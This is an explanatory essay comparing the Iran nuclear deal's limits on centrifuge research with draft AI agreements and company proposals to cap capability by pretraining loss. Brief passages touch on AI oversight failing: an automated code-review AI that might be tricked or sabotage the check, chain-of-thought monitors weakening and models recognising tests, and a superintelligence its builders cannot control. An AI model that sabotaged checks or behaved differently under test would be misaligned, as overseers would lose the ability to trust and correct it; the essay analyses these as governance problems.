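Section T, the final part of the annex, restricted work on the bomb itself. Iran agreed not to develop or use computer models that simulate nuclear explosives, and not to work on explosively driven neutron sources, which can start a chain reaction. It needed the Joint Commission's approval to work on certain detonation systems and high-speed cameras for non-nuclear purposes. As Brookings points out, some of this work has other uses. Unlike the limits on centrifuges, Section T had no end date.

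*Iran's Military Sites and the Nuclear Deal* (Albright and Heinonen, 2017) says that Section T closed a loophole in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by explicitly banning such preparations. But Section T did not mention the IAEA or describe how to check compliance. Russia argued that the agency therefore had no authority over it, while the agency and the Western powers disagreed, according to a Reuters report in Business Recorder. When Reuters asked the IAEA's director, Yukiya Amano, whether he had the means to verify Section T, he replied, "Our tools are limited." He asked the Joint Commission to clarify what technology the section covered and what the agency's role was (Murphy, 2017, *IAEA Chief Calls for Clarity on Disputed Section of Iran Nuclear Deal*).

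The Carnegie Endowment (2017) defended the deal by quoting the IAEA's August 2017 report, which said verification of Section T was continuing. Carnegie added that Amano had called more clarity helpful rather than necessary. His remarks are compatible with the report, because the agency could study whatever information it received and still have no way to find a program on a computer. Inspectors had a better chance of recognising detonation equipment or flash X-ray cameras, but Albright and Heinonen thought inspectors would have to visit military sites to do so. Iranian officials said those sites were off limits, and as of August 2017 the IAEA had not visited one since the deal took effect.

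Iran's earlier weapons programme shows how slowly evidence of computer modelling can emerge. The IAEA found that Iran had modelled implosion and nuclear yield, but much of the detail about the programme came from an archive of what appear to be official Iranian documents. Israeli intelligence obtained the archive and made it public in 2018, about 15 years after the main programme ended.

### "Roughly 10" and "quality assurance"

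The limits took effect on 16 January 2016, and disputes over centrifuge research soon followed. The research plan allowed a cascade of "roughly 10" IR-6 centrifuges in the early years, but Iran ran 13 to 15. Albright wrote that most people took "roughly 10" to mean 9 to 11, and the United States and its European allies insisted on 10. Iran had also built eight IR-8 rotor assemblies by August 2017, when the deal allowed it to test at most one with uranium.

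A less visible dispute concerned Kalaye Electric, a centrifuge workshop in Tehran. Iran was allowed to spin new rotors there for "quality assurance", to check that they were sound. Albright reported allegations that Iran was using this allowance to carry out more mechanical tests of the IR-8 than the deal permitted. Engineers check a rotor by spinning it and recording how it vibrates, and they can use the same recordings to improve the design. Inspectors could count the tests, but they could not tell from the count alone why the engineers had run each one. The same difficulty in determining purpose had made the Biological Weapons Convention hard to enforce.

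Neither dispute brought Iran noticeably closer to a bomb. Because Iran recombined the gas from its IR-6 cascade, running five extra machines added no enriched uranium to its stock. The concern was that Iran's engineers might learn how to build better centrifuges, but in 2017 they were mostly finding that their design did not work. The carbon-fibre bellows kept failing, and all but one of the IR-8s had broken, along with many of the IR-6s. Albright called the resulting drop in centrifuge numbers "accidental compliance" and warned that Iran might use the breakages to justify making many more rotors.

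Albright, a persistent critic of how the deal was working, complained that the IAEA had left many of these problems out of its public reports. Even so, the disputes compare well with the American-Soviet argument over the SS-25 missile, in which the two sides could not agree on the basic measurements. In Iran, outsiders knew how many machines were in the cascade but disagreed about terms that the negotiators could have defined more precisely. Pressure from the other participants seems to have settled the question of the IR-6.

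### Safety or delay

The deal's critics objected most strongly to its end dates.

| Commitment | Duration |
|---|---|
| 5,060 IR-1s and the main limits on centrifuge research | 10 years |
| Enrichment to 3.67%, the 300-kilogram stock and enrichment only at Natanz | 15 years |
| Tracking of rotors and bellows | 20 years |
| Monitoring of uranium from the ore stage | 25 years |
| Section T | No end date |

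The Institute estimated that by the end of year 13, Iran would have about 12,500 SWU a year from IR-2ms or IR-4s and about 2,070 from one cascade each of IR-6s and IR-8s. The total is roughly three times the original output, so the Institute cut its estimate of the breakout time from 12 months to 4. It acknowledged that this simple scaling might understate the time. Iran said it wanted to expand afterwards to 100,000 SWU a year. At 5,000 SWU per bomb, such a programme could enrich enough natural uranium for a bomb about every 18 days.

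On this view, the limits let Iran prepare for their expiry, because engineers could develop the IR-6 and IR-8 at a permitted pace for ten years and then install machines they already understood. The Institute also doubted that the other participants could do much if Iran moved faster than planned after year 10, because Iran called its research plan a "voluntary commitment".

Supporters compared the deal with what Iran might have done without one. The Belfer guide estimated breakout time at two to three months before the deal and about a year during its first decade. Without a deal, according to the guide, Iran could have cut the time to weeks or days by adding more and better centrifuges. Some contributors expected breakout time to return to two or three months in year 15, while others expected only a few weeks. The guide concluded that the deal would make a breakout at Iran's declared plants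 impractical for at least 15 years but would leave Iran free to expand afterwards.

The cap on centrifuge numbers did most to lengthen breakout time in the first decade. The limits on research mainly affected how far breakout time would fall once the cap ended. Heinonen thought that making advanced models work on a semi-industrial scale would take at least three years, so if Iran had done no research before year 10, it would have had to wait long after that to use them. The negotiators gave up part of this delay by allowing work on the IR-6 and IR-8 to continue. A stricter rule might have added several more years of safety, if Iran had accepted it.

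A temporary delay can be valuable because it gives governments time to negotiate a longer agreement, and a country's leaders or aims may change in the meantime. The 2015 deal never reached the dates that worried its critics, because the United States left it in May 2018, less than two and a half years after the limits took effect.

### Iran's research after the American withdrawal

President Trump withdrew from the deal and restored American sanctions. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year, then began to abandon them in stages. In September 2019 it announced that it would no longer observe any restriction on centrifuge research.

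| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | Iran tests 72 IR-6s together, and 135 by June |
| November 2020 | A cascade of 174 IR-2ms starts enriching uranium at the main Natanz plant |
| February 2021 | Iran stops giving the IAEA data from its monitoring devices, and is testing an IR-9 with uranium |
| April 2021 | Iran begins enriching uranium to 60% |
| June 2022 | Iran removes monitoring devices the IAEA had installed under the deal |
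| May 2025 | About 1,740 IR-6s, 5,390 IR-2ms and 2,090 IR-4s are in production |

In 2017, Iran was running IR-6 centrifuges in a small, unreliable test cascade. In 2021, it used them to produce uranium enriched to 60%. Under the deal's original schedule, Iran would have been testing roughly 20 IR-6s that year and keeping none of the uranium they enriched. Iran claims that its IR-9 can produce 40 to 50 SWU a year, but the claimed output of a single machine is a poor guide to how it will perform in a cascade.

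According to Lincy and Milhollin, Iran's two production plants had a capacity of about 47,000 SWU a year in May 2025. The deal would still have limited Iran to about 5,000. The gap is some evidence for the supporters' view of what the limits were preventing. But it may overstate the limits' effect, because Iran expanded partly to pressure the United States to lift sanctions and might have expanded more slowly without that motive.

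Enriching uranium to 60% takes more than 90% of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Lincy and Milhollin calculate that enriching enough of this 60% uranium to 90% for one bomb takes only 96 separative work units (SWU). At that point Iran's plants could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for five bombs in about a week, though turning the gas into metal and building the weapons would have taken longer.

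### Knowledge that no agreement could take back

When American and Iranian negotiators tried to restore the deal in 2021 and 2022, they had to consider what Iran had learned in the meantime. The Arms Control Association (2022) estimated that Iran could undo most of its breaches within three months by shipping out or diluting its extra uranium, and by dismantling the new centrifuges and putting them under seal. But Iran would keep the knowledge it had gained about how its advanced centrifuges performed.

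The association thought this knowledge might have only a slight effect on the 12-month breakout time, because the IAEA would immediately notice if anyone reinstalled the machines. Voûte and Lincy were more worried, arguing that some of Iran's gains in nuclear capability would be permanent, whatever agreement it signed, and that better centrifuges made secret plants easier to hide.

The two assessments differ mainly because they consider different routes to a bomb. If Iran used its declared plants, inspectors would be watching the stored centrifuges, and knowing how to run them would save engineers only a little time. In a secret plant, engineers could use that knowledge without seals or cameras to hinder them. According to Iran Watch, American intelligence agencies have long considered secret sites the main nuclear weapon threat from Iran.

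Even a small secret plant could now enrich enough uranium for a bomb. Lincy and Milhollin assume that each IR-6 produces 6.6 SWU a year, so one cascade of 174 would produce about 1,150. If Iran fed it 60% enriched uranium, the cascade could in theory make a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium about once a month, and its centrifuges would take up less space than a tennis court. The research limits were meant to keep Iran from getting a reliable centrifuge of this kind, and restoring them after Iran had one could not have the same effect.

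The break in monitoring made the problem worse. The IAEA had kept a continuous count of rotors and bellows, but from February 2021 it could not see data from the workshops that made them. Iran allowed some cameras back in 2023 but did not let the agency see the recordings. By May 2025 Iran was operating more than 9,000 advanced centrifuges, so the rotors for a hidden cascade of 174 would have been less than 2% of that number. Inspectors returning after several years would have to rely largely on Iran's own account of how many rotors it had made.

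Similarly, a developer that resumed AI research during a lapse in an agreement would keep what it had learned. Even if it later deleted a forbidden model, its staff would still know which training methods had worked.

### The strikes, the snapback and the talks in 2026

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The attacks removed far more centrifuges than any agreement had, but they also ended most of the remaining inspections. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which the IAEA has been unable to verify since the strikes. IAEA director Rafael Grossi has said this could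 be enough for up to ten bombs.

Inspectors were due to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the strikes began. They cancelled the visit, and the IAEA says it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

Britain, France and Germany then used the deal's strongest penalty, the "snapback". Any participant could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran, whereas the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation of itself under the Biological Weapons Convention. The three governments started the process on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as legally void.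 The snapback restored the sanctions as intended, but it could not bring back the inspectors or reverse six years of research.

The ten-year limits on centrifuge research would have expired in January 2026 in any case. On 28 February Israel and the United States attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that nuclear facilities were hit in the war. A ceasefire followed on 8 April. According to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026), Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on 18 June that gave them 60 days to agree on Iran's nuclear programme and the removal of sanctions, but they made too little progress.

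Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026) lists the issues that June as enrichment limits, the uranium stock, the dismantling of key sites and snap inspections. Negotiators were no longer discussing how many IR-6s Iran could test. Latin Times' *U.S. and Iran Reportedly Weigh Memorandum That Would Freeze Enrichment* (2026) describes a framework under which Iran would stop enriching uranium for 15 to 20 years and dismantle its facilities. Such a ban would avoid disputes over phrases such as "roughly 10", since any enrichment would be a violation. Enforcing it would still depend on finding secret plants, which Iran's better centrifuges have made harder.

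In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks, but would resume its obligations when conditions allowed. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that nothing technical prevented inspectors from returning. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, answered that this blamed the victim for the aggressor's actions, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. Inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station since the war of June 2025.

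Iran sent the United States a nuclear proposal through Qatar that month but said it would discuss it only after Washington met seven demands (The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reviews mediators' proposals on nuclear program's future*). Iran's security chief repeated that its enriched uranium would not leave the country (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). In early December the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said "the path of diplomacy is not closed". Any new agreement would have to begin with an inventory, because the IAEA lost track of Iran's newly made rotors in 2021 and of its most highly enriched uranium in 2025.

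## Draft agreements that would ban AI research

The Iran deal combined a cap on the number of centrifuges with limits on research into better ones. The fullest draft agreement on AI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), similarly combines a cap on the compute used to train a model with a ban on research that would make models better or cheaper to train.

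Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wrote the draft agreement. They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until researchers know how to do it safely. They think that could take decades. They believe that nobody yet knows how to give such a system reliable goals, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that nearly all other countries would eventually join. The MIRI staff concede that neither government currently wants such an agreement.

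### Why the draft does not rely on compute alone

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with less than 10²² FLOP | Developers need no approval |
| Training a new model with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers must report the run in advance, get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and use only listed methods |
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
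| Further training of a model older than the agreement, with more than 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Allowed only at monitored sites |

The limit on chips makes the limits on training harder to break. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At full speed, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. The authors call their numbers best guesses. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher 2025) had put the limit at eight H100-equivalents in August 2025.

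The draft's upper threshold was low even when it was set. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴. Under the draft, people could keep using those models but could not train them much further. The threshold was set this low to leave a margin for algorithmic progress, which makes a training run of a given size produce a more capable model each year.

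They use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates of a 3-fold to 60-fold fall each year. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, a hundred times the upper threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Time until a 10²⁴ run is enough | Time until a 10²² run is enough |
|---|---|---|
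| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 4 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

After the time in the last column, a developer could train the dangerous model without telling anyone. The coalition could keep lowering the thresholds, but inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. The authors think nobody should monitor home computers, even if it were possible.

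Progress can also come in jumps, with little warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold in one step, which equals nearly two years of progress at the threefold yearly rate. A new approach to AI might need far less compute than any current method. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that a cap on compute would not pause AI development, because algorithms and training data would keep improving. Barnett, one of the draft's authors, classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Negotiators trying to restore the 2015 deal faced the same problem with Iran's knowledge of its advanced centrifuges.

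A research ban might only delay superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that better algorithms will eventually let people build it on widely accessible hardware.

### What Article VIII would forbid

Article VIII of the draft restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute needed
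- methods of training AI outside monitored sites, or of getting round the compute thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The article covers chips for much the same reason the Iran deal covered centrifuges. A data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity for the same work, so its owner can hide it more easily.

An international office, the Research Controls division, would classify all restricted research as controlled or prohibited. Scientists could continue controlled research if their government monitored it and let the division review it. They would have to stop prohibited research, and no country could fund, host, teach or publish it. The draft does not say which of the four kinds of research would be controlled and which prohibited.

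The division could also redraw the boundaries as the technology changed. The ABM Treaty's parties argued for years over whether its definitions covered new inventions, and a standing body with this power might settle such questions faster. In an emergency, the head of the coalition's technical body could change the boundaries immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Either country could therefore block a lasting ban on a new method it was about to benefit from.

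The draft exempts research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. This condition may be hard to apply. Suppose a team working on medical scans finds a way to train its model with half the usual compute, and the method also works for language models. The team could not have foreseen this restricted result when it began its permitted work. The draft would have each government set up a secure channel for reporting such "inadvertent discoveries".

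A broader version of *Article VIII* appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. This version restricts any improvement in the methods behind frontier models that would make them more capable or efficient, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The November draft exempts minor improvements by adding words such as "significantly" and "dramatically", but officials would have to decide what those words mean.

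The November draft may also leave developers another way to improve AI models. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes techniques that do not change a model's parameters, such as prompting (giving the model better instructions). Developers can often get better results from an existing model by improving its instructions or letting it work on a problem for longer. The draft's commentary says the ban should include better algorithms for running models, but the list in Article VIII mentions only methods of training them.

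### How well the precedents fit

The authors cite a precedent for almost every article. They say these precedents show that governments can adopt such measures, but don't show that the measures will work.

The precedent cited for the draft's compute thresholds is the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, on the argument that a numerical limit prevents disputes over the meaning of words. That limit still led to a long dispute over how to measure yields. The draft avoids part of that problem by specifying how to count operations at different numerical precisions. Inspectors would also see the training code and data before a permitted run began, so they would not have to estimate the run's size from a distance.

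The main precedent for the research ban is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under its "born secret" rule, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. The act shows that a democracy can restrict scientific ideas, but it controls who may learn about the research, and American laboratories kept designing bombs. The MIRI draft would stop the research itself, including in government laboratories. Scarce materials also reinforced nuclear secrecy, because a person who learned how to build a bomb still needed plutonium or enriched uranium. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) points out that the physical barriers to AI development are much lower.

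American export rules on cryptography resemble AI restrictions more closely, because they applied to algorithms and software. Until 1996 the government used these rules to hold back private work on encryption, then relaxed them as companies came to need encryption for ordinary business. AI already has far more commercial uses than encryption had then, so a government would face stronger pressure to relax its restrictions.

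Two other precedents concern scientists. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. This shows that researchers may accept limits on their own field, but the guidelines were voluntary and let most of the research continue. From 1994, the International Science and Technology Center gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills to other countries. A similar programme could help AI researchers who lost their jobs under a ban, though it would have to compete with offers from secret projects.

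In his August 2025 talk, Scher also cited the Biological Weapons Convention as evidence that the world already forbids some research. The convention's text covers development rather than research, but it comes closest to the draft in trying to stop a whole line of work. The Soviet Union violated it, which makes it a discouraging precedent.

### Ways to check a ban on research

In that talk, Scher called verification of the research ban a weak point of the plan and described his list of methods as a "kitchen sink approach". In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers who might break the rules. A government might run a secret project in data centres unknown to inspectors. An established AI company might continue forbidden work alongside its legal business, although he expects such companies to generally obey the law. Academics and others with few resources might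 continue the research out of conviction, but he thinks they would make slow progress unless they found a new approach to AI.

He lists 28 mechanisms in four groups.

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organisations that might do forbidden research | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, signed statements from staff, review of research before publication |
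| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods, monitoring of what models are doing |
| Spread of dangerous models and methods | 3 | Preventing the development of models that could do AI research |

Five of the 28 measures are not verification in the usual sense. One would have national leaders declare publicly that taking part in secret AI development is a serious offence, even for people following orders.

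Whistleblowers could expose a secret project. Scher proposes anonymous channels and large rewards, modelled on an American programme for reporting financial crime. That programme gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties the government collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The MIRI draft would also void any contract that stopped an employee from reporting a violation, and countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Governments could set this up quickly and cheaply, but it might work slowly. The Soviet biological weapons programme had a huge staff, yet its scale stayed secret for seventeen years. A project in which AI did most of the research would have fewer people who could report it.

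Inspectors would interview AI researchers about what they had worked on since the ban began. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of everyone who could contribute. Inspectors could interview many of them regularly, but the draft lets a researcher's own government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, and a scientist in a secret state project would be unlikely to confess in front of an official from that state.

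Resident auditors would work full-time inside companies that used to develop frontier models. Since 1978, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant to observe daily operations. An AI auditor would have a harder job, because the same experiment might improve a permitted product or help develop a forbidden training method. Inspectors in Iran faced the same difficulty with "quality assurance" tests.

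Automated code review would use an AI system to screen a company's code, experiment records and research documents. The system could report only suspected violations, such as a new training algorithm, so that foreign inspectors would not see the company's other secrets. American officials had raised the risk of exposing such secrets as an objection to the biological weapons protocol. Inspectors would still need to be sure that the system had seen all the code, that nobody had tricked it, and that it was competent and not sabotaging the check itself.

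Inspectors would check the training code run on monitored chips for methods that were not known before the ban. Under the MIRI draft, they would compare every run above 10²² FLOP with a list of approved techniques. Researchers might develop a method in secret on a few chips, but they would probably want a large data centre to train a powerful model with it, and most large data centres would be monitored. Like a limit on missile flight tests, this check applies at a later and more visible stage than the research. It would miss a project that had a large secret data centre.

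Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the best ways to find secret projects. For declared organisations, he prefers automated methods, especially code review and monitoring what AI models are used for. He also considers reviews of training runs especially valuable. He thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem, partly because many experiments need too few chips to be detected reliably.

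He hopes the law itself would deter much of the forbidden research. If such research could lead to prison, he guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. He is unsure how easily countries could verify a ban and sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism.

AI progress has already weakened one of the draft's assumptions. The authors thought that models in mid-2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up AI development much, so the agreement could concentrate on new training and let people keep using existing models. METR's October 2026 study of Anthropic suggests that newer models are already speeding up AI research. An agreement signed now would have to monitor the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which the authors said would be necessary once models could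 substantially automate AI research. Barnett adds that such automation would make limits on human researchers far less effective.

### Surveillance and the suppression of science

To enforce a research ban, governments would have to watch scientists who had committed no crime. The MIRI draft provides for tracking the employment of people who once worked on restricted topics or now work on related ones. The website version of *Article IX*, which covers verification of the research ban, also provides for monitoring their whereabouts. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of his mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He considers whistleblowing one of the mechanisms least open to such misuse.

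The draft acknowledges that an authoritarian government could abuse the system, and it proposes international control, narrow powers and openness as safeguards. It argues that continuing the race is more dangerous, because whoever controlled a superintelligence might gain unrivalled power, and at present that could be between one and ten people. This argument is convincing only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon, because anyone who thinks it is a century away would be accepting the surveillance now to prevent a distant danger.

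The ban on publishing and teaching would also face a legal challenge in the United States. Mark and Scher conclude that a scheme to classify AI research would be a "prior restraint", a government order that stops people from publishing. American courts presume such orders unconstitutional, so the government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher noted in 2025 that no court had yet been shown such damage from AI. Their conclusion is more credible because Scher has an interest in finding such a ban lawful.

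The Supreme Court has never ruled on the born-secret rule. The nearest test was in 1979, when *The Progressive*, an American magazine, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Mark and Scher think Congress would have to pass a new law before any agency could classify AI research. They expect a licensing system for releasing AI models to fare better in court, but such a system would not stop the research.

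*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyses an American-Chinese pause in which both countries make their research transparent instead of keeping it secret. Openness would avoid much of the conflict with free speech and help each side see what the other had learned. But it would also spread any discovery that made training cheaper, which the MIRI draft is meant to prevent.

### Cheating by one side

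In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that the United States would obey an AI agreement and China would not. They say China wants limits because it is behind and hopes to catch up while others slow down. They also think meaningful verification is almost impossible, since the same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack.

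Their evidence about China's intentions comes mainly from its conduct under trade agreements, and they also cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet cheating on arms control. The Soviet record was more mixed than they suggest, since the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention but probably kept to the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. Their objection that models have many uses is strongest against rules on how people use AI. It is weaker against the MIRI draft's limits on training, because inspectors would not need to know what a model was for to enforce them.

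Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would each run their own verification rather than rely on trust, and the coalition would have to share all its information with both. If a country violated the agreement, others could impose sanctions and eventually act to disrupt its AI development. Scher added in his talk that superintelligence differs from nuclear weapons because it might kill the people who built it, so cheating would bring no advantage. This argument would deter only leaders who believed it, and a government that expected to control its superintelligence might still see much to gain from cheating.

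The draft's rules would make it hard to expose a violation by China or the United States, the two leading powers. A country could request an inspection of a suspicious site anywhere in the coalition, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of approval. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either power could block any inspection of its own territory, as the Soviet Union could under the Biological Weapons Convention. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model because its members have no right to refuse a short-notice inspection, although no country has yet requested one.

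Breakout time could also be short, because the draft lets countries keep their chips. A government that abandoned the agreement could start a large training run in its existing data centres. The drafters considered having countries destroy their chips and chip factories, which might then take a decade or more to rebuild. They decided to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they rely on monitoring and the threat of enforcement to prevent a breakout.

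Dodge and Hochberg would instead have the United States and its allies deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and access to American models, while developing AI as fast as possible. Their plan would not require China's agreement, but it would also need enforcement. They describe Chinese customers reaching restricted chips through cloud services, and alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips through Singapore. The plan would also leave AI research in the United States unrestricted, so it would not address MIRI's concern that an American company might build a superintelligence it cannot control.

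## Company proposals to cap measured AI capability

A ban on research, such as the one in MIRI's draft, leaves inspectors to decide which experiments are forbidden. A cap on a measured result instead lets developers use any method, as long as their models stay within a numerical limit. The 150-kiloton limit on underground tests worked this way, since designers could test any device with a small enough yield. In late 2026, OpenAI proposed a similar limit for AI, and Anthropic published a detailed reply.

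Compute is the easiest thing to cap, but it has become a poor measure of what a model can do. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. California and New York laws use that figure to define frontier models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's proposal would measure how much a model has learned, regardless of the compute used to train it.

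### How pretraining loss works

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks such as writing code, and the developer's software rewards the better attempts. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text after pretraining and before RL.

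Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The developer takes text and looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of those probabilities. Suppose two models read "The ship" and must predict the next three tokens one at a time.

| Correct token | Model A's probability | −ln | Model B's probability | −ln |
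|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| the | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| harbour | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Average (loss) | | 0.94 | | 0.64 |

Perplexity is the number e raised to the power of the loss, about 2.6 for model A and 1.9 for model B. Model B's uncertainty is roughly that of a choice between 1.9 equally likely tokens. Developers use far longer samples and keep them out of the training data so that a model cannot score well by memorising them.

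### OpenAI's scores and the missing first limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a model's intelligence comes from this kind of prediction and that other techniques mostly harness that intelligence. On 22 November 2026, he proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He also published OpenAI's scores, acknowledging that they would help competitors judge the company's position, but he considered shared safety measures more urgent.

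The scores cover 13 models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives GPT-3.5's loss as about 0.99. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 0.761, and an unreleased model from the same month scored 0.732.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). At that loss, a model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 50%, compared with 37% for GPT-3.5. Pachocki admits that he does not know what the new capabilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them.

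Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would have to reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Those monitors read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and he expects them to work less well on stronger models. He also expects models to become better at recognising when they are being tested.

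On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes their two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Their first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

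Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Pachocki had not named a first limit either. The condition for passing the limit is just as vague, because a successor to chain-of-thought monitors is only one example of what might meet it. The 1974 test treaty needed an agreed measurement only of yield. A capability limit that lifts when monitoring improves needs agreed measurements of both capability and monitoring, and nobody has proposed one for monitoring.

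The companies may not have long to settle this. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, calculates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, the loss of OpenAI's unreleased model would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four. At the older rate, the same progress would take one and a half to two and a half years.

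The faster rate comes from only a few models. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the curve's shape was a measurement artefact. The post expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI admitted its text sample was small.

### One number on two scales

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss figures in return. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed Pachocki's openness and agreed that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

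One problem is that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). On Anthropic's scale, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 0.237 and the original Claude, from March 2023, scored 0.313. If every company applied a limit of 0.7 to its own figures, Anthropic would have broken it with its first model, while OpenAI would still be within it.

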